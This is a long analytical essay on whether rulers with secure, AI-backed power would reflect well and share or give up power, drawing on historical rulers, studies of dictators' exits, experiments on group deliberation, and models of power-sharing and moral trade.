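Seneca tutored Nero, who became emperor of Rome in 54 CE at the age of 16. For several years, Seneca and the commander of the guard largely ran the government, by most accounts quite well. But Seneca depended on Nero for his position and much of his enormous wealth. His essay *On Clemency* praises Nero for never having shed blood, though Nero had probably poisoned his stepbrother not long before. After Nero had his mother killed in 59, Seneca helped justify the killing to the Senate, according to the historian Tacitus. Six years later, Nero ordered Seneca to kill himself.

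Seneca's *On Clemency* argues in part that mercy keeps a ruler safe, because people protect a king they love. A ruler whose power is secure could ignore this argument. Seneca's good influence also seems to have come from making decisions for the teenage Nero, and it faded once Nero wanted to make them himself.

Catherine II of Russia seemed a much better student. In 1767 she published her *Instruction*, a guide for a commission that was to write new laws. She took much of it from the Enlightenment thinkers Montesquieu and Beccaria, and it condemned torture. That same year, her government forbade serfs to petition her against their masters. She later extended serfdom in Ukraine and gave hundreds of thousands of peasants to her favourites and officials.

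The French philosopher Denis Diderot spent about five months in St Petersburg from October 1773 and often talked with Catherine the Great. According to a French diplomat's memoirs, she later said that Diderot worked only on paper, which puts up with anything, while she had to work on human skin, which is far more ticklish. Noble officers had led the coup that brought her to power, and nobles owned the serfs, so she might have lost the throne by freeing them. But that risk doesn't explain all the gifts of peasants she made, some of them to her lovers.

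Diderot also depended on Catherine, who had bought his library and paid him a salary to look after it. He wrote his bluntest criticism after leaving Russia, saying that the way to prevent serf revolts was to have no serfs. Catherine read it only after his death and dismissed it as babble.

An AI advisor wouldn't need a salary and wouldn't have a friend like Dion, and a ruler with secure power wouldn't need the nobles. These differences would remove several obstacles the philosophers faced. But a ruler could still be as vain as Dionysius or, like Nero, have no reason to keep listening once he no longer needed help.

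### One king, two countries

Leopold II ruled two countries in very different ways at the same time. In Belgium he was a constitutional monarch who needed his ministers' agreement, and during his reign the country gave all adult men the vote and passed its first laws on child labour. In the Congo, which he owned personally from 1885 to 1908, nobody could overrule him. His agents took hostages and burned villages to make people collect rubber, and his soldiers cut off hands. Historians disagree about how many people died, with estimates as high as ten million.

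Bueno de Mesquita has argued that accountability explains the difference, since Leopold had to satisfy many people in Belgium and hardly anyone in the Congo. But the two countries differed in other ways. Leopold never visited the Congo, and like many Europeans of his time he considered Africans inferior. Racism can't be the whole explanation, because Mobutu Sese Seko, who was Congolese, also plundered the country when he ruled it from 1965 to 1997. He amassed around $5 billion, by an estimate Rizio and Skali cite, while average income fell by more than half.

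Character still matters alongside accountability. Leopold's conduct in Belgium reveals little about his values, because institutions limited what he could do there whether or not he was kind. In the Congo he could have stopped the abuses but chose the money, which reveals more. A ruler with secure power would have that freedom everywhere, although, as Herd points out, he wouldn't need people's labor as Leopold did.

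### What history can't contain

No ruler has ever had secure power, reliable information and unlimited time all at once, and most have had none of them. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that about two-thirds of the dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 fell to coups. If fear causes most cruelty, as it seems to have done in Zimbabwe, then secure rulers would behave better than past rulers did. But fear also causes some good behaviour. The new leaders in Melnick's study rewarded their supporters and the public because they needed them, and Leopold respected Belgian laws because he had to. To the extent that rulers have been kind only because they needed people, secure rulers would behave worse than past rulers did.

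Past rulers also lacked good information, so better-informed rulers would probably cause fewer famines and commit fewer other blunders than they did. A ruler who wanted his people fed and knew the true size of the harvest would usually feed them. But bad information has also helped bring down some of the worst rulers. Egorov and Sonin list Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union among dictators' disastrous decisions. With perfect advice, he might have won, or he might have known not to invade and stayed in power.

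The lack of time is the hardest to correct for. A ruler who needed two hundred years to outgrow his hatreds would have died first, so history can't rule out the slow improvement Herd expects. It can't rule out slow decline either. Some old rulers may have behaved worse because their minds were failing, which wouldn't happen to a ruler who didn't age. But countries have often improved because their rulers died. Treisman argues that leaders become more conservative the longer they stay, and that growing prosperity usually leads to democracy only after the leader has gone. Franco and Brezhnev both died in office, and within a decade their countries were much freer. If they had been immortal, those changes might have depended on them changing their minds.

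## Do rulers ever give up power because they have thought it over?

The subjects of a ruler who never ages can't count on his death to end his rule, so they would have to hope he decides to hand over power. Many past rulers have left office peacefully, but few seem to have done so because they concluded that nobody should have so much power.

### How rulers leave

*Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza) describes a dataset of about 3,000 periods in office in 188 countries between 1875 and 2004. About 65% ended in a "regular" way, that is, under the country's own rules. Another 19% ended irregularly, usually through a coup, a revolt or an assassination, and 6% ended with the leader's natural death. These figures include democracies, and regular exits include election defeats and term limits as well as voluntary retirement, so they don't measure how often rulers give up power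 willingly.

Autocrats leave less peacefully. In Svolik's data, about two-thirds of the dictators who served between 1946 and 2008 lost power by unconstitutional means. Newspaper obituaries of 297 dictators from roughly the same period suggest that 7% stepped down entirely by choice. Another 22% did so partly by choice, for example by accepting an election defeat when they could probably have stayed by force.

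Some of those who stepped down kept a good deal of influence. Lee Kuan Yew resigned as prime minister of Singapore in 1990 but stayed in the cabinet for two more decades. In 1988 he had warned Singaporeans that he would get up even from his grave if he felt something was going wrong.

A dictator's death doesn't usually disperse his power either. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime survived the following year in 87% of cases (*When dictators die, stability reigns*, 2016), so Spain after Franco was unusual.

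### Telling choice from pressure

*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020) examined 270 moves towards democracy since 1800 and counted a move as deliberate if the leader was still in place when the reforms began and there was no good evidence that he had blundered into them. Averaged over eight definitions of democratization, 23% of the moves were deliberate. In 3%, the ruler fell without making any clear mistake. The other 74% followed at least one mistake. Augusto Pinochet of Chile, for example, called a plebiscite in 1988 because he was sure he would win. When he lost, he demanded emergency powers, and the other members of the junta refused.

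Even the 23% includes many rulers who had little choice. A leader could meet both of Treisman's conditions while foreign troops occupied his capital, and occupation and international pressure were among the common reasons for deliberate reform. About a third of the deliberate cases fit one of five standard theories, in which rulers share power to prevent a revolution, get citizens to fight a war, beat a rival party, reduce corruption or end a deadlock. None of these theories requires a ruler to decide that he was wrong to have so much power.

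Some of the cases counted as mistakes may involve sincere reformers, however. In 7–12% of cases, the mistake was to promote someone who then undermined the regime. Franco's chosen successor, Juan Carlos, helped dismantle the dictatorship. Treisman counts this as Franco's mistake, but Juan Carlos acted deliberately. His motives were mixed too, since he thought the monarchy needed modern institutions to survive.

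A ruler's free choice to step down can be hard to tell from a forced one. In Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman compares a cornered dictator who steps down to a chess player who resigns because he can't avoid checkmate. Reynaldo Bignone, Argentina's last military ruler, handed power to an elected government in 1983, after the army had lost both the Falklands War and its authority. The American Foreign Policy Council's *Dictator Demise Study* (2019) lists this as voluntary retirement but notes the protests against him. Treisman thinks Bignone saw no other option.

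Treisman's percentages also describe only countries that became freer, so they leave out rulers who thought carefully about sharing power and decided against it.

### Four rulers who let go

Diocletian had ruled the Roman Empire for twenty years when he abdicated in May 305 and made his co-emperor, Maximian, do the same. Their two deputies took over. Diocletian had been seriously ill the previous winter. Lactantius, a Christian writer who hated him for persecuting Christians, says that one of the deputies, Galerius, bullied him into leaving. In Lactantius's account, Diocletian told his soldiers that he was weak, needed rest and was handing over to stronger men. But he seems to have started building his retirement palace on the Adriatic years earlier, so he may have planned to go anyway. Within a few years, his successors were fighting one another. Former colleagues asked him to come back,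 but a later Roman writer says he refused, telling them they wouldn't ask if they could see the vegetables he was growing.

The emperor Charles V ruled Spain and its American colonies, the Netherlands, much of Italy and the Holy Roman Empire. Starting in 1555, he gave the Empire to his brother and nearly everything else to his son. He was 55 and had severe gout. He was also losing his long struggle against Protestantism, and had left his brother to agree to a peace that let German princes choose Lutheranism. In his farewell speech in Brussels, he listed his many journeys, said his strength was gone and asked forgiveness from anyone he had wronged. The speech sounds like honest reflection, but that reflection didn't make him more tolerant. In retirement beside a Spanish monastery, he urged his daughter, who was governing Spain, to punish its Protestants severely.

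Jigme Singye Wangchuck, the king of Bhutan, gave power to people outside his family. In 1998 he handed the daily running of the government to ministers elected by the National Assembly, and gave the Assembly the power to remove him by a two-thirds vote. He then ordered a democratic constitution. In 2006, aged 51 and apparently healthy, he abdicated in favour of his son, although many Bhutanese begged him to stay. Bhutan elected its first democratic government in 2008. The king argued that a country shouldn't depend on one man who had become king by birth and not by merit.

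The king of Bhutan had some practical reasons to reform. India had absorbed the neighbouring kingdom of Sikkim in 1975, and Nepal's king was losing his throne. The political scientist Samuel Huntington described a "King's Dilemma", in which a monarch who modernises his country creates new groups that demand a share of his power. Reforming early may have helped the dynasty avoid this dilemma. *Why Monarchy Persists in Small States*, by Corbett, Veenendaal and Ugyel, treats Bhutan as a country where monarchy has survived. The king's respect for self-government also had limits. In the early 1990s, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people, about a sixth of the population, fled Bhutan or were forced out by his government. Hardly any have been able to return, so they had no vote in the new democracy.

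Chiang Ching-kuo, who had once run Taiwan's secret police, inherited a one-party state from his father. In 1986 he let opponents form an illegal party, and the next year he ended nearly four decades of martial law. He also said that nobody in his family would succeed him, and told his party that the times were changing. But he was under a lot of pressure. The United States had broken off diplomatic relations in 1979, and in 1984 gangsters working for his military intelligence service had murdered a critic in California, which angered Congress. He also had severe diabetes, and was still president when he died in January 1988.

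Chiang may not have expected his party to lose power. According to Inside Story, the political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong call Taiwan's transition "democratisation through strength", because such leaders expect to keep winning after they allow competition. Chiang's party did hold the presidency until 2000. Most of the transition took place under Lee Teng-hui, Chiang's chosen vice-president, whom the party later expelled.

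Diocletian and Charles show that a ruler can get tired of power, but both passed it to a few men whom their subjects couldn't remove. An heir might have better values than the old ruler, but if he doesn't, people are no more able to correct him unless power is dispersed. Ashoka felt remorse but kept the land he had conquered. The king of Bhutan went furthest, and he is the only one of the four whose reasons, as far as anyone can tell, were mainly about how a country ought to be governed.

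### Would good reflection tell a ruler to step down?

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that one person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices as he pleases, even if he never does. A slave with a kind master may live comfortably, but he has to keep his master in a good mood. If Pettit is right, a ruler who gives everyone health, wealth and peace still wrongs them by keeping the power to take it all away. Leaving that power to a kind son wouldn't help, and neither would lending people power that the ruler could take back.

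The philosopher Matthew Kramer disagrees. He imagines a gentle giant who could easily enslave a village but hates the idea and goes to live alone in the hills. Kramer thinks the villagers are no less free because of what the giant could do, since he almost certainly won't do it. A kind ruler might make the same argument about himself. But unlike the giant, he hasn't left, and if he lives for a million years, his subjects also have to worry about how he might change.

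A ruler who rejects Pettit's argument might still share power because he could be wrong about what is good. Let *p* be the chance that his values are seriously mistaken. Suppose that sharing power would improve the future by *g* if they are, because other people could correct him, and make it worse by *c* if they aren't. He should share power when:

*p* × *g* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If the best possible future is worth 1, *g* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.2, a ruler should share power if he thinks there is more than a 25% chance that he is seriously mistaken. A ruler who puts the chance at 1% will keep all his power. But he has good reason to distrust that estimate. Mao was sure about collective farming, and a ruler whose advisors flatter him will feel sure whether or not he is right. He could check how often equally certain and powerful people turned out to be right.

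There are also good arguments for keeping power. A ruler who has found out what makes the future best may think that giving half the galaxies to people who disagree would waste most of those galaxies' value, as Ines and Tomas each thought of the other's plan. Some of the people he shared power with might be sadists or zealots. Herd also fears that many people with powerful AIs would be more dangerous than one person with one. Diocletian's successors went to war with one another, and a ruler who had given up control of his AI might be unable to stop a war like theirs.

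So a ruler who stays in power hasn't necessarily reflected badly. Suppose 100 rulers reflect, and 50 end up with good values and 50 with bad. Of those with good values, 40 keep power because they are confident, and so do 48 of those with bad values. About 45% of the 88 who stay have good values, which is close to the original 50%. Of the 12 who share power, 10 have good values. Under these assumptions, sharing power is fairly strong evidence that a ruler has reflected well, but keeping it is only weak evidence that he hasn't.

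The ruler's subjects might want him to share power even if he is probably good. With the same values of *g* and *c*, they should prefer sharing if they think there is more than a 25% chance that he is badly mistaken. They may be much less sure of him than he is of himself, but he makes the decision, using his own estimate of that chance.

### What secure power would change

Leaving office is dangerous for many rulers. In data from Goemans and colleagues, only 19% of leaders who lost power irregularly avoided exile, prison and death over the next year, compared with 93% of those who left by the rules. Tanaka (2016), in *Retirement planning for dictators*, argues that autocrats make their retirement safer by holding competitive elections. Someone who had seized control of the world would have even more reason to fear punishment. But he could keep an AI bodyguard and give up everything else,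 so fear wouldn't have to stop him from stepping down.

Secure power would also remove most of the reasons rulers have had for giving it up. Diocletian, Charles and Chiang were all ill, whereas this ruler would be healthy and never need an heir. Running an empire wore Charles out, but a superintelligence could do all the work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) argue in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* that leaders liberalise when they fear the public more than their own insiders, and tighten control when they fear the insiders more. A ruler with secure power would have no reason to fear either group.

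A ruler with good AI advisors would also make fewer mistakes. Argentina's General Galtieri invaded the Falklands because he was sure Britain wouldn't fight, and a good advisor would have told him otherwise. If three-quarters of moves towards democracy depended on errors like this, better advice would make such moves much rarer. Nearly all of the remaining quarter involved some pressure. A secure ruler would therefore share power only out of conviction, and Bhutan is one of the very few places where that has happened.

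### Giving up some of it

A ruler who isn't ready to step down could accept a term limit. Corrales and Stokes (2026), in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit*, studied 27 cases since 1999 in which elected leaders weakened their country's democracy. Twenty of the leaders left office without establishing full authoritarian rule, six of them because of term limits. But these leaders faced voters and parties that could punish them for staying. If a ruler promised to leave after a century, nobody could hold him to it unless he had built an AI to enforce the promise. He might also choose a successor just like himself. Andrés Manuel López Obrador of Mexico accepted his term limit partly because an ally he had picked would follow him.

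Dividing control would do more to limit the damage from a ruler's mistakes. He could keep half the galaxies and let other people govern the rest by their own values. If he turned out to be wrong, his mistakes would affect only his half, though he would still be free to do terrible things there.

A veto could prevent that. Suppose he kept every other power but let an elected assembly forbid torture and the creation of minds that suffer, anywhere and forever. A kind ruler would lose almost nothing, because he wouldn't want to do those things. He could accept the veto even if he were certain of his values and thought that sharing power more widely would be a waste. A sadist would lose what he most wanted, so refusing this veto would be much more worrying than refusing to step down.

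## Does reflecting as a group help?

If several people take power together, each may have to give the others a veto, even if he would refuse one to an outside assembly. They could correct one another's mistakes and block one another's worst ideas. They could also talk one another into something worse than any of them wanted at first, or fight until only one remained in power.

### Safety in numbers

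Suppose each of five rulers has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw in a plan. If they notice flaws independently, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 83%. Rulers with similar backgrounds or the same AI advisor would tend to miss the same things, so the group's chance would be lower.

Herd thinks a small group is probably safer than one ruler, because roughly averaging a few people's wishes would remove most of the risk of horrible values taking charge. This depends on how the group combines its wishes. If one in ten of those who win power is a sadist, which is Herd's highest guess, and five rulers are chosen at random, there is a 41% chance that the group includes at least one sadist but less than a 1% chance that sadists are the majority. If the rulers vote on everything, or if any of them can veto cruelty, the sadists will almost never get their way. But if they divide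 the galaxies and each does as he likes, sadists will control a tenth of the galaxies on average, the same as if a single ruler had been chosen at random.

Literally averaging people's values is riskier than voting, because stronger preferences get more weight. A sadist who wanted suffering a hundred times as much as each of his colleagues minded it would be outvoted, but the group's average preference would still be for suffering.

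Vetoes can also block good changes. If the group already has digital servants who suffer, and one member likes things as they are, the servants will go on suffering.

### Talking among the like-minded

When people who already lean the same way discuss a question, they often end up leaning further that way, which psychologists call group polarization. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs separately discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives became more conservative.

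Discussion can have a similar effect on punishment. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman studied over 500 mock juries, with more than 3,000 members in total, in *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000). The juries systematically awarded more money than their median member had favoured beforehand. When the jurors rated how severe a punishment should be, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. So if five rulers each wanted to punish a defeated enemy harshly, they might agree on an even harsher punishment after discussing it.

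*The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers* (Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley, 2023) describes a larger experiment that compared like-minded groups with mixed ones. The 724 participants each supported one of Britain's two main parties, and most of them spent half an hour on Zoom, in groups of six to eight, discussing a government plan to restrict asylum. Beforehand, average support for the plan on a scale from 0 to 10 was 7.8 among Conservatives and 2.2 among Labour supporters. Afterwards, the gap between the parties was more than one point wider among people who had talked only to their own side than among people in mixed groups. Some of that difference may have come from the two sides moving closer together in the mixed groups.

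Polarization could occur because people in a like-minded group hear more arguments for their own side, want to fit in, and feel surer of an opinion once others share it. An AI could supply the missing arguments, but it would be less help to a member who hid his doubts to stay popular. Sunstein (2009) adds that when a group separates itself from outsiders, its members can dismiss whatever outsiders think, so nothing interrupts the polarization. A ruling group could stay separated in this way for centuries.

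Discussion doesn't always polarize people. Hobolt and colleagues note that like-minded groups have sometimes become more moderate when the discussion had rules encouraging respect and openness, similar to those in deliberative polls of ordinary citizens. Rulers who wanted to could have an AI run their meetings this way.

An experiment in Germany tested a choice closer to a ruler's, which is how much to keep. Jachimowicz and Puppe (2025), in *Deliberation in Group Decisions*, gave 216 people ten points each (worth €5) to divide between themselves and a local refugee organisation. They decided alone, then in groups of three after chatting anonymously for up to 15 minutes, then alone again. In groups made up entirely of selfish people, members first kept 9.04 points on average. They voted to keep 7.19 as a group, but went back up to 8.58 when alone again, which wasn't significantly different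 from where they started. Selfish people in mixed groups moved further, from 8.81 to 6.52, and then went back up to 8.45.

So talking made selfish people more generous only while they were deciding together. A ruling group's subjects would therefore do better if the group made binding decisions in its meetings than if its members talked and then acted separately. Selfish groups also kept less when everyone had to agree (6.8 points) than when the median vote decided (7.6). But these people were giving up about a euro in front of strangers, and a ruler might care less about looking fair to colleagues he had known for a thousand years.

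Rulers can also choose their colleagues, which participants in experiments can't do. Suppose five rulers score 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8 out of 10 for how much they care about their subjects, for an average of 4. If the others remove the one who scores 8, the average falls to 3 without anyone changing their mind, and the group loses the member most likely to object next time.

### How one man gets rid of the others

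Svolik (2012) argues that every dictatorship has to control the public and settle how the people at the top share power. A superintelligence might give the rulers complete control of the public and still leave them fighting one another.

In Svolik's *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, a dictator can use his position to gain power at his allies' expense, and they can deter him only by threatening a coup. No court can enforce their agreement to share power, since a court strong enough to do so would limit the power they all want to keep.

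Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, work out when the threat stops being credible. Let *κ* be the share of all power that a group needs to govern, and *λ* the share that the leader holds himself. He recruits allies who hold the remaining *κ* − *λ*. To replace him, a rival has to assemble *κ* without him. People outside the ruling group hold 1 − *κ*, so the rival needs another 2*κ* − 1 from the leader's allies. The fraction of allies who must desert is:

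(2*κ* − 1)/(*κ* − *λ*)

Each time a leader gains power, it becomes harder for his allies to stop him from gaining more. Suppose governing takes 60% of all power. A leader who holds 10% falls if 40% of his allies desert him. If he holds 30%, two-thirds must desert, and if he holds 40%, all of them must.

Secrecy makes the bargain more fragile, because the allies can't tell a bad year from a leader who is stealing from them, and they may rebel against an honest leader. Committees with regular meetings and clear rules can help by letting everyone see the accounts. But Boix and Svolik argue that these institutions work only while the leader has reason to fear his allies.

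The Soviet Union shows how such a committee can fail. After Lenin died in 1924, the Politburo was supposed to lead the country collectively. Stalin, who controlled many party appointments, sided with Zinoviev and Kamenev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin against Zinoviev and Kamenev, and then turned on Bukharin. By the end of 1940, Zinoviev, Kamenev and Bukharin had been shot after show trials and Trotsky had been murdered in Mexico. The Politburo's formal rules had hardly changed, but a few men whom Stalin picked now made the main decisions, often late at night and without keeping records. Between 1950 and 1952, when Stalin was ill and often away, his colleagues met without him around forty times a year, with agendas and committees. Collective leadership returned after his death. Most of these men had served him for years, so his weakness explains the change better than their characters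 do.

Mexico's rulers shared power for much longer. The country had more than 50 presidents in its first four decades of independence, or about one every nine months. In 1929 its leaders founded what became the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which held the presidency until 2000 and came to replace the president every six years without violence. Magaloni (2008), in *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, argues that a promise to share power is credible when a party controls who gets political posts and people expect the party to last. An ambitious politician then has a reason to wait for his turn. Rulers who didn't age could also take turns as leader, and they would have even more reason to wait because they would all live to see their next turn.

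Reliable AI could remove two of the causes of breakdown. The rulers could build a system that obeyed only their joint orders and reported every order to all of them. It would enforce the bargain and end the secrecy, so nobody would need to threaten a coup.

But it wouldn't stop some members from using the rules to join forces against others. Suppose any majority may expel a colleague and take his share, and everyone looks ahead. Two rulers are safe, because neither is a majority. With three, two can expel the third. Four are safer, because if three of them expelled the fourth, one of the three would be next. With five, four can expel the fifth and then stop. When Zinoviev and Kamenev helped Stalin against Trotsky, they evidently didn't foresee that he would turn on them next. A rule that no majority could ever expel anyone would prevent this, but it would also protect any member who was a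 sadist.

AI's effect on power-sharing also depends on whose orders it takes when the bargaining starts. If it already obeys one member, he may be able to govern alone and have no reason to sign an agreement. Otherwise, AI could make power-sharing more stable than it has ever been.

### Trading instead of agreeing

Rulers who share power securely don't have to agree about what is good. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes trades that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria cares about animals and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each thinks the world is better for it, though neither has persuaded the other.

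Forethought's essay on convergence suggests that such trades could be worth far more to people who control galaxies. In its example, Annie cares about worshipping her god and Claudia cares about the environment. Suppose they are rulers who each own half of every star system. Annie can house worshippers in habitats built from asteroids, so asteroids provide 90% of what she wants and planets 10%. Claudia wants wild planets, so for her the percentages are reversed. If each uses only her own half, each gets 50% of what she would get from owning everything. If Annie takes all the asteroids and Claudia all the planets, each gets 90%.

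Now suppose Annie shares power with Bob, who wants everyone to worship a different god. They both want all the asteroids and planets, and nobody can worship both gods at once. Whatever Annie gains, Bob loses, so if they own equal halves, no trade can improve on 50% each. Annie has more in common with Bob than with Claudia, but she can gain much less by trading with him. Ines and Tomas, the two utilitarians who wanted different kinds of happy minds, have the same problem.

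If Annie thinks that worship of Bob's god is as bad as worship of hers is good, and he thinks the same in reverse, an even split is worth nothing to either of them. They could instead give up their temples and fill the galaxies with something they both value a little, such as music. Ord imagines a similar trade between Rebecca and Christopher, who plan to give $1,000 each to opposite sides of a fight over gun control. They both give the money to Oxfam instead, because they both like Oxfam and their original gifts would have cancelled out.

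A group may also be kinder than any of its members would be alone. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that people who care more about themselves than about others can still all gain by agreeing to pay for something they all want to exist. Suppose each of five rulers values a unit spent on himself at 1 and a unit that anyone spends on the poor at 0.3. A lone ruler with these values would keep everything. But if all five agree to give a unit each, every one of them loses 1 and gains 1.5. With *n* rulers who each value help for the poor at *w*, the agreement benefits them all when:

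*n* × *w* > 1

If the figure were 0.1 instead of 0.3, five rulers would be too few and the group would need at least eleven. This is a reason to prefer a larger ruling group even if its members are no better than those of a small one.

### Threats

Bargaining also gives the rulers a reason to threaten one another. Forethought gives the example of someone who doesn't care about animals and threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless a person who does care hands over resources. The kinder a ruler is, the more his colleagues can extort from him this way. If he gives in, the kindest member of the group ends up with the least, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer.

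A few such refusals could ruin the future. If resources spent causing suffering do 100 times as much harm as resources spent well do good, as in the earlier example of a sadistic ruler, the harm from spending 1% of resources on carrying out threats would outweigh the good done with the other 99%.

Herd's preferred case, a lone ruler, has the advantage that he has no colleagues to threaten him. A group could tell its AI never to carry out a threat of this kind, but any member who expected to profit from threats would have a reason to vote against that. Forethought thinks some sides might not accept such a system. The rulers might find it easiest to agree at the start, before they knew which of them would come to care most about other beings' suffering.

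### People who have no seat

Voluntary trade protects only the people making the trade, since none of them has to accept less than they would have had without it. Ord at first sets aside whether a moral trade might be bad for anyone else, but when a small group rules, nearly everyone is outside the trade. If people already live on the planets that Annie gives to Claudia, for example, Claudia may evict them to let the forests grow back, and both rulers would be pleased with the trade.

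Forethought also warns that a small group is less likely to include anyone with the correct moral view. If one person in a thousand held that view and would act on it, five people chosen at random would have about a 0.5% chance of including one. If the group had no such person, no member would trade for what that view values most.

One ruler who cared about the people on the planets could pay Claudia to let them stay, but he would have to keep caring about them for as long as she wanted the forests.
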